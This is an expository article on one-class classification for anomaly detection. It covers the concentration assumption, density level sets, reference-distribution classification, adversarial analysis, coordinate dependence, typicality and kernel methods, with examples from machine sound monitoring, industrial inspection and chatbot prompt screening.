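# Anomaly detection without anomalies in training: one-class classification, the concentration assumption and representation collapse

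## Learning from normal examples alone

One-class classification methods are machine-learning methods that learn from examples of a single kind and then judge whether a new example belongs to that kind. They are mainly used for anomaly detection, where they learn from examples of normal behaviour, such as the sound of a working fan or the questions people usually ask a chatbot, and flag whatever falls outside it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) lists applications including card fraud, network intrusion, industrial damage, medical diagnosis and astronomy.

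A method trained only on normal examples depends on those examples lying close together in the space where it draws its boundary, a condition researchers call the concentration assumption. Older methods fix that space in advance. Newer ones let a neural network learn it from the same examples, but the network can then reach a perfect training result by mapping every input, normal or not, to one point. This outcome, called collapse, leaves the network unable to detect anomalies.

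### Why the anomalies are missing

DCASE, a recurring research challenge on the automatic analysis of sound, includes a task on machine monitoring. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's version. Contestants receive recordings of 6 to 16 seconds from fans, gearboxes, sewing machines, toy drones and other devices, and must build a detector that distinguishes faulty machines from normal ones. The training set holds 1,000 clips for each type of machine, all from machines working normally. Recordings of faulty machines are scarce and cover few kinds of fault. A customer may own a single machine of a new type and have no recordings of faults, and breaking it in every possible way to collect some would be expensive.

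Factories that inspect their products with cameras face the same shortage. Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues (2021), in *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*, point out that manufacturers tune their processes to produce as few defects as possible, so they have many defect-free images and few defective ones. Often nobody knows beforehand which defects will occur.

Chatbots may face kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet, so there are no examples to train on. Companies commonly screen prompts with a classifier trained on known harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours attackers, because the defender has to keep extending a catalogue while an attacker needs only one new form of prompt. They trained a detector on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful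 ones. Their argument applies better to attacks that rely on strange wording than to harmful requests in plain English, which may differ from harmless ones by a few words.

An ordinary two-class classifier uses labelled examples of both classes to learn the boundary between them. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recordings of healthy fans and 50 of fans with a worn bearing. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets, perhaps a high whine from the worn bearings. A loose blade makes a low knock and no whine, and nothing in the training data forces the classifier to label it faulty. Ruff and colleagues note in their review that anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, so a set of labelled anomalies rarely represents the whole range. Known anomalies can still help a detector, and for photographs they help far more than this reasoning suggests. In *Rethinking Assumptions in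 Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) found that 64 random pictures, used as stand-ins for anomalies, were enough for a plain two-class classifier to beat the specialised methods on one image benchmark.

The shape of the boundary causes a separate difficulty, and the name "one-class" comes from early work on it. Mary Moya's 1989 report from Sandia National Laboratories, *One-class generalization in second-order backpropagation networks for image classification*, described networks that learned to classify images of vehicles. A simple linear network recognised the vehicles from new angles but could not distinguish them from everything else. Moya gave the reason in a 1993 paper, *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications*, which said that many network classifiers "use open decision boundaries". A straight line across a plane is an open boundary.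 It divides the plane into two unbounded halves, one for each class, so an object unlike anything in training still receives one of the two labels. A closed boundary, such as a circle around the known examples, leaves the rest of the plane outside.

The vocabulary spread through the 1990s. In *Cueing, feature discovery, and one-class learning for synthetic aperture radar*, Koch, Moya and colleagues (1995) applied the idea to finding targets in radar images. Reference works usually credit a 1996 paper by Moya and Don Hush with the term "one-class classification", though Moya had already used the phrase in the 1989 report.

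### Normal data, anomalies and contamination

Normal data are examples of the behaviour that counts as ordinary in a given task. "Normal" here does not refer to the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. An anomaly is an input that does not come from the normal behaviour, or that is very improbable under it. The review by Ruff and colleagues formalises the second criterion. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of normal data, which is high where normal examples are common and low where they are rare. The anomalies are all points x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some small cut-off τ.

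An example can meet one half of the definition without the other. A cracked gear that sounds exactly like a whole one is an anomaly by origin, but its recording is perfectly probable for a healthy machine, so no detector can catch it from the sound alone. Conversely, a healthy machine occasionally makes an odd noise, which is improbable but normal in origin. Some authors therefore use separate words. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty. Since the same methods are used to look for all three, Ruff and colleagues call all of them anomalies.

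So far the training data have been clean, meaning that every example in them is normal. Many real collections only come close. A machine may have begun to wear out, unnoticed, while somebody was recording it. Contamination is the name for undetected anomalies inside training data that people assume to be normal. If η is the contamination rate, the training data follow the mixture

P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻,

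where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data and P⁻ that of anomalies. With 1,000 clips and η = 0.01, about ten clips record a faulty machine, and a boundary that takes in all 1,000 takes in those faults as well.

Researchers disagree on how much this difference matters. *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021), a survey of methods for images, distinguishes one-class classification, where all training data are normal, from outlier detection, where the task is to sort an unlabelled mixture. It argues that methods for one problem do not carry over directly to the other. Ruff and colleagues answer that certainty about every training example is rare in practice, and that mostly normal data call for much the same model, with weaker assumptions about how clean the data are. Which position is more reasonable depends on η. A few faults in a thousand clips leave most of the boundary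 where it was, and a method can allow for them by leaving a small share of the training data outside it. As the share of faults grows, the method has to exclude more healthy clips too.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Most detectors give each input an anomaly score, a number meant to be higher for less normal inputs, and flag the input if its score is above a threshold. A false alarm is a normal input that the detector flags, and a miss is an anomaly that it doesn't flag.

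In a hypothetical test set of six clips, the four from healthy machines score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the two from faulty machines score 4 and 9.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 7 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 |

No threshold gets all six right, because one healthy clip scores higher than one faulty clip. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A bank that blocks a customer's card at every alarm will accept some missed fraud to avoid angering customers. A fraud team that can investigate only a fixed number of cases a day cares about how many of the top-scoring cases are real fraud.

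Researchers who compare detectors usually want a figure that does not depend on the threshold, and the standard one is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Nishida and colleagues compute it by pairing every anomaly with every normal clip and counting the pairs in which the anomaly scores higher:

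AUC = (pairs in which the anomaly scores higher) / (anomalies × normal inputs).

In the example there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The clip with score 9 scores higher than all four healthy clips and the clip with score 4 scores higher than three of them, so the AUC is 7/8, or 87.5%. A perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. If every input receives the same score, every pair is a tie. The usual convention counts a tie as half, which gives an AUC of 50%, while the DCASE formula counts it as zero, which gives 0%.

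An AUC can also fall below 50%. For one type of machine in the DCASE data, a simple baseline detector had an AUC of 76% on healthy clips recorded under the main training conditions, but only 38% on those recorded under changed conditions, which supplied just 10 of the 1,000 training clips. Healthy machines in the changed conditions got higher anomaly scores than faulty ones more often than not, because the detector was responding to a change that had nothing to do with faults.

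In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot safety detection with and without labelled unsafe examples. On six language models, their two detectors, trained only on safe inputs, reached AUCs from 76% to 94%, while a simple classifier trained with labelled unsafe examples reached 97% to 99%. Labels therefore help when future unsafe inputs resemble the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues argue for one-class detection when they do not, as with new jailbreaks and kinds of harm that nobody has labelled.

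A detector with a high AUC can still make a poor alarm system when anomalies are very rare. If a monitor hears 10,000 healthy clips and ten faulty ones, and flags 1% of the healthy clips, it raises 100 false alarms and at most ten true ones. Some papers therefore also report the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate. Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold so that their detector catches 95% of harmful inputs, then measure the share of safe prompts it flags. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts from Twitter, that share was 2.0%, against 75.2% for the best competing system. However, the safe prompts in that test came from collections of chatbot instructions, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between tweets and instructions.

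### Low-level and semantic anomalies

Anomalies can also be low-level or semantic. A low-level anomaly appears in the fine detail of the input, such as a scratch on a metal part, a cut in the weave of a carpet or a typing error in a text. A semantic anomaly differs in what the input is or means, such as a photograph of a dog among photographs of cats. Every small patch of the dog photograph may look normal, because cats have fur too.

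The distinction affects which detectors can work. One can measure the distance between two images by comparing their pixel values. Ruff and colleagues observe that by this measure a dog can be closer to a cat with similar fur than two cats of different breeds are to each other. A boundary around the cats in pixel space would then have to include the dog or exclude some cats. To catch the dog, a detector needs a space in which whiskers and pupil shape count for more than colour. To catch a cut in a carpet, it needs fine detail, because a description that keeps only the general content of the picture ("a grey carpet") omits the cut.

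### The benchmarks

Two kinds of test dominate research on images, and they fall roughly on either side of this distinction. The one-vs-rest protocol starts from a dataset already sorted into classes. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues illustrate it with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The experimenter trains the detector on zeros only, treats the digits 1 to 9 as anomalies at test time, and then repeats the process with each of the other digits as the normal class. Researchers use Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten sorts of animal and vehicle) in the same way. Papers normally report the mean AUC over all the classes, with several training runs for each class from different random starting points. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still follows this routine, with ten runs per class, and adds twenty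 problems from CIFAR-100, one for each of its broader groups of classes.

The protocol uses existing labels and supplies thousands of anomalies. These anomalies are semantic. They are whole objects of a different kind, unlike the subtle faults that an inspector looks for. For CIFAR-10 they also outnumber the normal test images nine to one, whereas in real monitoring normal examples outnumber anomalies.

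MVTec AD, the industrial counterpart, comes from MVTec, a machine-vision software company in Munich. Bergmann and colleagues photographed five textures, including carpet, leather and wood, and ten objects, including bottles, screws and toothbrushes. The training set has 3,629 images without defects. The test set has another 467 good images and 1,258 defective ones, with 73 types of defect such as scratches, dents and contamination (here meaning dirt on the product). The dataset also marks the defective pixels in each defective image, so researchers can test whether a detector locates the defect as well as whether it flags the image.

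Each of the fifteen categories is a separate one-class problem with its own training images, and papers average the results over categories, as *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) does. This average gives the 42 test images of toothbrushes the same weight as the 167 of pills. The training sets are small for deep learning, ranging from 60 images for toothbrushes to 391 for hazelnuts. By 2025, the leading methods differed by less than a percentage point in how well they outlined defects. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with transparent and overlapping objects and very small defects.

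### Neural networks in brief

Many of the methods that compete on these benchmarks use neural networks. A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes

output = ReLU(Wx + b).

The entries of the table W are the weights, which set how strongly each input number affects each output number. The entries of b are the bias terms, constants that the layer adds whatever the input is. The layer then applies an activation function to each result. ReLU, the one used here, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a nonlinear function like this between layers, a stack of layers could do no more than a single one. With weight 2 and bias −1, an input of 3 gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and an input of 0 gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. With weight 0 and bias 4, the output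 is 4 for every input.

The list of numbers a layer outputs is a representation of the input, and the function that produces it is a feature map. Anomaly detectors often draw their boundary among representations. Chen and colleagues, for instance, start from the representations inside a chatbot's network, which for some models are lists of about 4,000 numbers.

Training means adjusting the weights and biases to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from what the designer wants. A common choice is the squared error, the square of the difference between the output and a target. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight and bias, how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. It then moves each a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. With a single weight of 2, no bias, an input of 1 and a target of 0, the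 output is 2 and the loss is 4. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is also 4, so a step of one tenth of the slope reduces the weight to 1.6 and the loss to 2.56. Further steps bring both towards zero, and a weight of zero gives an output of 0 for any input.

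## Why a boundary needs the concentration assumption

An engineer with 1,000 recordings of healthy machines can measure a detector's false alarm rate by keeping some recordings out of training and counting how many trigger an alarm. The healthy recordings give no information about the miss rate, because it depends on where faulty recordings fall, and the engineer has none of those.

### Normal data cannot bound the miss rate

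Suppose a detector accepts every input inside some region A, which holds 95% of normal data, and flags the rest. A fault could make a machine sound like a healthy one, except that the faulty machine never makes the odd noises that healthy machines make 5% of the time. Every recording of this fault would fall inside A, so the detector would miss all of them. The same can happen with any region that accepts some normal data, because anomalies could follow the normal distribution inside the region and never occur outside it. More training data would not help, because the problem remains even if the engineer knows the distribution of normal data exactly.

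Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a similar result for anomaly scores. If different inputs can share a score, then for any score computed from a single input, even with full knowledge of the normal distribution, there are anomalies on which it does no better than chance. Suppose the normal data come from a two-dimensional Gaussian whose density depends only on distance from the centre, and points with lower density get higher scores. Anomalies that all lie due east of the centre, at the same spread of distances as the normal points, get the same spread of scores, so the AUC is 50%. A score that took direction into account would catch them, but it would fail on some other set of anomalies.

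The assumption that normal data and anomalies never overlap is still too weak, even if real faults do not imitate healthy machines so closely. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* for the closely related problem of recognising inputs that do not come from the training distribution. A finite training set leaves infinitely many possibilities for the gaps between its points. A cautious learner might accept only the points that are normal under every possibility. If it can assume only non-overlap, it will accept nothing but the training examples, and every new healthy recording will set off an alarm.

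The cautious learner can succeed under a stronger assumption, that anomalies always lie more than some distance τ from all normal data. It can then accept every point within τ of a training example, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as examples accumulate. The number of examples it needs depends on the distribution of normal data, unless the width of the normal region is also limited. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar guarantees when normal and anomalous data do not overlap and one of them has a smoothly varying density.

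### The assumption and the region it defines

Most one-class methods rely on a condition about density instead of distance. Ruff and colleagues state the concentration assumption as follows. There is a threshold τ ≥ 0 for which the set

{x : p⁺(x) > τ}

is non-empty and small, where p⁺ is the density of normal data and "small" usually refers to volume. Normal data may still occur outside this set. A standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, gives some density to every number on the line, yet about 95% of its values lie between −1.96 and 1.96.

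Anomalies, by contrast, need not be concentrated and may spread without limit. This half of the assumption answers the argument about region A by ruling out anomalies that cluster where normal data are densest.

The set {x : p⁺(x) > τ} is a density level set. Raising τ shrinks it towards the most probable points, and lowering τ to zero gives the whole range of normal data. A user normally chooses the share of normal data to leave outside, α, and lets that fix the threshold. The target is then the minimum-volume set,

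C_α = the region C with the smallest volume λ(C) such that P⁺(C) ≥ 1 − α,

which coincides with the level set {x : p⁺(x) > τ_α} for a suitable threshold τ_α, provided that no stretch of the density is exactly flat at that threshold.

The smallest region that holds 95% of normal data is a density level set, because any other region that holds 95% can be made smaller by a swap. Suppose such a region includes a patch of density 0.1 and leaves out a patch of density 0.4. Removing a piece of the first patch with volume 0.04 takes away 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 of the probability, and adding a piece of the second with volume 0.01 restores 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. The region still holds 95% of the data, but its volume is 0.03 smaller. Such swaps are possible until every point inside the region is denser than every point outside it. The resulting region can have several separate pieces. For example, a fan that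 runs at two speeds may need one piece for each speed.

The most straightforward way to find C_α is to estimate the whole density and then threshold it. Ruff and colleagues point out that this generally needs the most data, since a full density gives the level sets for every α and the user needs only one. The one-class support vector machine and SVDD, two kernel methods, estimate a single region directly.

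### When the level set is the best choice

A level set looks like a sensible region to accept. Whether it is the best one depends on the anomalies. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, gives the best test when both distributions are known. Let p⁻ be the density of anomalies. Among all tests with a false-alarm rate of at most α, the one with the fewest misses flags x when

p⁻(x) / p⁺(x) > k,

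with k set so that the false-alarm rate is α. This fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose now that anomalies are uniform, so that p⁻(x) equals the same constant c everywhere in a bounded space. The rule becomes c / p⁺(x) > k, or p⁺(x) < c/k. The best test therefore flags the points of low normal density and accepts a level set.

If anomalies are uniformly distributed over a space of volume V, an accepted region C with volume λ(C) contains a fraction λ(C)/V of them. The detector misses these anomalies, so it misses the fewest when C is the smallest region that still holds a fraction 1 − α of the normal data.

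Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian and three detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate. The first accepts the level set from −1.96 to 1.96, the second flags only values above 1.645, and the third flags only values between −0.063 and 0.063. The table gives their miss rates for three kinds of anomaly.

| Detector | Anomalies uniform on [−10, 10] | Anomalies Gaussian around 3 | Anomalies within 0.05 of 0 |
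|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts −1.96 to 1.96 | 19.6% | 14.9% | 100% |
| Flags only values above 1.645 | 58.2% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Flags only the strip around 0 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0% |

If anomalies are uniform, the first detector accepts 3.92 of the range's 20 units and so misses 19.6% of them. The second accepts 11.645 units and misses 58.2%. The third accepts nearly the whole range, including values such as 9 that a healthy machine would practically never produce. If anomalies cluster around 3, the second detector does better than the level set, because half of the level set's false alarms fall on the left side, where there are no anomalies. If anomalies cluster around zero, only the third detector catches them. We cannot choose among the three detectors using normal data alone, since each flags 5% of it.

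The 19.6% miss rate also depends on the range of the anomalies, which the engineer does not know. If the anomalies were uniform on [−100, 100], the level set would still rank first but would miss only 2.0% of them.

The result extends from single thresholds to AUC. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that, for uniform anomalies, scoring by low normal density gives the highest possible AUC because it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes density estimation on the training data as the best possible method in theory, which is true if anomalies are uniform but can be badly wrong otherwise. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) notes that most work on the problem implicitly assumes uniform anomalies, and that level-set methods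 can do arbitrarily badly when anomalies are far from uniform and overlap heavily with normal data.

### Classification against a reference distribution

The assumption that anomalies are uniform is one choice among many. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, let the user choose the distribution. They call it the reference distribution, μ, and define an anomaly by comparing the data with it. Where both have ordinary densities, let

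h(x) = (density of the data at x) / (density of μ at x).

An input is anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, for a threshold ρ > 0, so the user defines anomalies by choosing both μ and ρ. Steinwart and colleagues remark that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform, so the user chooses only ρ.

Their main result turns the search for a level set into ordinary two-class classification. Label the training data +1, draw artificial points from μ and label them −1, and mix the two so that a share s = 1/(1 + ρ) of the points are real. The probability that a point at x is real is then

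η(x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s).

This probability exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s = ρ. A classifier that picks the more probable label at every point therefore has the boundary of the level set {h > ρ} as its decision boundary.

In the Gaussian example, μ is uniform on [−10, 10], so the reference density is 0.05 on that interval. The Gaussian density at 1.96 is 0.0584, so h is about 1.17 there. Setting ρ = 1.17 gives s = 0.46, which means a mixture of 46% real and 54% artificial points. The probability that a point in this mixture is real is about 87% at 0, 50% at ±1.96 and about 7% at 3.

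This reduction also gives researchers an error they can estimate. The natural error of a level-set detector is the size, under μ, of the region where its answer is wrong, which nobody can compute because the correct region is unknown. The classification error, however, is easy to estimate from fresh normal data and draws from μ. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of detectors approaches the best possible classification error if and only if its regions approach the true level set. Two detectors can therefore be compared without real anomalies, but the comparison is only as relevant as μ, and a detector that does better against uniform noise may do worse on real anomalies such as worn bearings.

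*Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (Zhou, Lau and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reduction to a ReLU network and proves that its boundary converges to that of the normal region. The artificial points serve only as a contrast to normal traffic and are not meant to resemble real attacks. Other methods replace the uniform reference with borrowed examples, such as unrelated photographs, which amounts to a different assumption about where anomalies lie.

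Blanchard and colleagues found a way to avoid the guess when unlabelled data from actual use are available. Suppose a share π of these data are anomalies, with density p⁻, and the rest are normal. Dividing their density p by the normal density gives

p(x)/p⁺(x) = (1 − π) + π·p⁻(x)/p⁺(x).

The right-hand side increases with the likelihood ratio, so both rank all inputs in the same order. A classifier trained to separate known normal data from the unlabelled mixture therefore learns the best possible test, whatever the anomalies look like and without knowing π. It would even find the anomalies crowded around zero in the table, because the unlabelled data would contain more values there than normal behaviour would produce. However, the detector can learn about anomalies only after enough of them have occurred.

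### When an adversary chooses the anomalies

An attacker who wants to evade a detector will not spread attacks uniformly. *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2006) treats one-class classification as a game against such an attacker. The learner knows the exact distribution P of normal events, over a finite set of possible events, and must keep the false alarm rate at or below δ. The attacker then chooses the distribution Q of anomalies.

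If the adversary knows the learner's rule and can choose any Q, a learner with a fixed rule misses every anomaly, because the adversary puts all of Q's probability on an event the rule accepts. A learner that can randomise does slightly better by giving every event that is possible under P the same probability δ of being flagged. With δ = 5%, it still misses 95% of anomalies, so even knowing P exactly is no better than flagging events at random at that rate.

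Low-density rejection flags the least probable events until it reaches the false-alarm limit. It is the best fixed rule in the worst case if the adversary's options satisfy a certain symmetry. Roughly, if the adversary may favour a common normal event over a rarer one, it must also be able to shift that advantage to the rarer event. Then the learner gains nothing by flagging the common event instead.

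Without the symmetry, flagging the rarer event can be the worse choice. Let P give three events the probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, with δ = 0.1, so that the learner can flag either the first event or the second but not both. If anomalies fall in these events with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, flagging the first event catches 1% of them and flagging the second catches 2%.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson then limit the adversary by requiring Q to differ from P by at least a fixed amount Λ. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

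D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ),

which is large when anomalies often produce events that are rare under P. The divergence in the other direction, D(P‖Q), would not restrain the adversary. It can be made huge by choosing a Q that almost never produces some single normal event, while the rest of Q hides wherever the adversary likes.

Under the useful constraint, the adversary's best Q needs at most two events, and the learner can compute its own best randomised rule by linear programming. In simulations with 50 possible events and 5% false alarms, both fixed and randomised rules were ineffective when Λ was small. At intermediate values of Λ, the randomised rules had clearly lower worst-case miss rates than the fixed ones. *Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) extends the game to continuous data. These results mean that a one-class detector protects a system only to the extent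 that attacks have to differ from normal use.

### The assumption depends on the coordinates

Volume, density and uniformity all depend on how the input is measured. The bands from 100 to 200 hertz and from 1,000 to 1,100 hertz are equally wide in hertz, but the first spans an octave and the second about a seventh of one. Anomalies distributed uniformly in hertz are therefore not uniform in octaves, and the smallest region holding 95% of normal sounds can change with the choice of scale.

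Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, take this to its limit. If an invertible function f maps each number x to a new coordinate, the density changes according to

new density at f(x) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density falls where f stretches the line and rises where f squeezes it. Let f be the cumulative distribution function of the data, which gives the share of normal data below x. Its slope at x is p(x), so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. The data are now uniform between 0 and 1, so a density score cannot rank them.

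In the Gaussian example, this map sends −1.96 to 0.025, 0 to 0.5 and 1.96 to 0.975. The level set becomes an interval of length 0.95. The regions accepted by the other two detectors also have a total length of 0.95 in the new coordinates, so all three are the same size. The map is invertible, so it loses no information. If anomalies were uniform in these coordinates, they would have the same distribution as normal data, and no detector could tell them apart.

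A similar construction works in any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh also show that a change of coordinates can rank the points in almost any order, including the reverse of the original. In two or more dimensions, it can exchange the densities of one normal point and one anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A representation in which the data follow a perfect Gaussian therefore does not guarantee that anomalies lie at the edge of that Gaussian.

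Their example with coloured pixels doesn't need an exotic map. Most of the pixels are near-black and spread over a cube of colour space with sides of 10 units. About one in a thousand is white, and these lie in a cube with sides of 1 unit. The white cube has a thousandth of the volume, so the two groups have about the same density. A person would see the white pixels as the outliers, but a density detector flags a rarer shade of dark grey.

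Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data, a detector's decision should not change when the same input is written in other coordinates. Density scores can change, because a change of coordinates f divides the density by |f′(x)|, but this factor cancels in a ratio of two densities. This is why the reference distribution μ of Steinwart and colleagues matters. If we transform μ together with the data, h(x) stays the same. We still have to choose μ, though, and choosing a uniform μ means choosing the coordinates in which it is uniform. Andi Zhang (2022) likewise argues in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that there is no reason to expect the density of normal data to be lower on anomalies, and that likelihood ratios are the principled method.

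Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath defended density by arguing that normal data and realistic anomalies do not overlap. Sampling from CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle images, would never produce a photograph of a house number. If the true normal density of such a photograph is zero, it stays zero in any coordinates, and a perfect density model would separate normal images from anomalies perfectly. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Their argument is stronger in practice, because many density models give every possible image a positive density. The detector then has to rank images by small positive densities, and that ranking depends on the coordinates.

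### In high dimensions the densest point is not typical

When inputs have many coordinates, almost all the data can lie in a thin shell around the centre. One example is a 100-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The squared distance of a point from the centre is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The distance itself stays close to 10, and about 95% of points lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from the centre.

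The centre is nevertheless the densest point, with e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times the density at distance 10. Hardly any data fall near it because the region around it has so little volume. A thin shell of radius 10 has 2⁹⁹ times the volume of an equally thin shell of radius 5, which more than makes up for the larger shell's lower density.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian over images, centred on a plain grey picture. The images that the Gaussian generates never look like the grey picture, even though it has the highest density. Because it lies inside every level set, a density detector would rate it the most normal image possible.

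Their alternative is the typical set, an idea from information theory. It contains the inputs whose log-density is close to the average for the distribution. For a batch of M inputs, the condition is

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε,

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the distribution. For a single point at distance r from the centre of the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the left-hand side simplifies to ½·|100 − r²|. It is 0 at distance 10 and 50 at the centre, so this test flags points that are too close to the centre as well as points that are too far away.

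Nalisnick and colleagues wanted to explain why some neural density models give higher density to unrelated images than to their own training images, a failure known as density inversion. They trained Glow, a normalising flow (an invertible network that gives each image an exact density), on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The typicality test flagged 42% of batches of two photographs and all batches of ten. It wrongly flagged about 1% of batches from CIFAR-10 itself.

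The test did much worse on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs in 100 classes, flagging only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on photographs of celebrities' faces, it gave images from both CIFAR collections nearly the same densities as the faces, and the test could not separate them. The test also needs batches, so it does not suit a monitor that screens single prompts or payments and cannot wait for ten attacks of the same kind.

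Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also object to the typical-set explanation and blame errors in the models instead. If house numbers lay in a dense part of the CIFAR-10 distribution, the two distributions would overlap, and no detector could separate single images perfectly. A wrong density model could then detect anomalies better than the correct one, for instance if its errors happened to turn its output into the likelihood ratio. They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice, since many other sets hold the same share of the data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) complicates both accounts. Some models of another type give unrelated images lower density, but experiments indicate that their densities for such images can be inaccurate, so a correct ranking does not show that the model is right. The typicality test also depends on the choice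 of coordinates. After the map that makes the data uniform, every point has the same log-density, and the test accepts everything.

The shell is compatible with the concentration assumption. In the 100-dimensional example, the level set that holds 95% of normal data is a ball of radius 11.15. Cutting a ball of radius 5 out of its middle would reduce its volume by less than one part in 10³⁴. Practically no uniformly distributed anomalies would fall into the hole, so it would make no measurable difference to detecting them. The hole matters only if anomalies gather near the centre, as blank pictures or recordings from a dead microphone might, and in that case the assumption about anomalies again fails.

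### A question of representation

This failure is common with semantic anomalies. Photographs of cats easily satisfy the first half of the concentration assumption because they occupy a tiny share of pixel space. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and choosing each one at random would produce something like television static. A boundary that encloses the cats will reject nearly all such images.

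But the anomalies in a one-vs-rest benchmark, such as dogs and ships, are photographs too. They have smooth surfaces, edges and plausible lighting, and occupy much the same small region of pixel space as the normal images. Anomalies drawn uniformly from pixel space look like static, so a detector that is optimal against them may still do poorly at detecting dogs.

Irrelevant measurements can hide an anomaly in a simpler way. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian example, a fault might shift just one of the 100 measurements by 4 standard deviations. A detector that uses only that measurement and accepts values from −1.96 to 1.96 has a 5% false alarm rate and misses about 2% of these faults. A density detector that uses all 100 measurements has the same false alarm rate if it flags points whose squared distance from the centre is above 124.3. It misses about 70% of the faults, because they raise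 the average squared distance only from 100 to 116, well within normal variation. In both cases the normal data are Gaussian and concentrated and the density is known exactly, so the difference comes only from the choice of measurements.

The concentration assumption therefore applies to data in a particular representation. A boundary is useful only if the feature map places normal data in a small region and leaves the relevant anomalies outside it. Normal data alone is enough to check the first requirement but not the second.

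## Drawing the boundary with fixed features

The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) and support vector data description (SVDD) both date from around 2000. Each bounds normal data in a space the user chooses beforehand, using a plane for the one-class SVM and a sphere for SVDD. These shapes rarely fit the original measurements. A sphere suits data that spread equally in all directions from one centre, but not recordings from a two-speed fan, which form two separate groups. Both methods therefore use a kernel, which implicitly maps the data into another space. A plane or sphere there can correspond to a curved boundary, or to several separate ones, among the original inputs.

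### A kernel stands for a feature map

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. For a suitable function, this number is also the dot product of two vectors,

k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩,

where φ is a feature map. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the kernel squares the dot product of two inputs. For (1, 2) and (3, 1) the dot product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so the kernel gives 25. The feature map that sends (a, b) to (a², √2·ab, b²) turns the two inputs into (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and their dot product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The kernel gives the same answer without computing the longer vectors. This saves little work here, but in some feature spaces the vectors are too long to write down.

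The usual choice in anomaly detection is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

whose feature space has infinitely many dimensions. The parameter γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With γ = 1, identical inputs have similarity 1, inputs one unit apart 0.37, and inputs two units apart 0.02. A large γ makes the kernel narrow, so that only close neighbours count as similar.

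Distances in the feature space also follow from the kernel alone:

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′).

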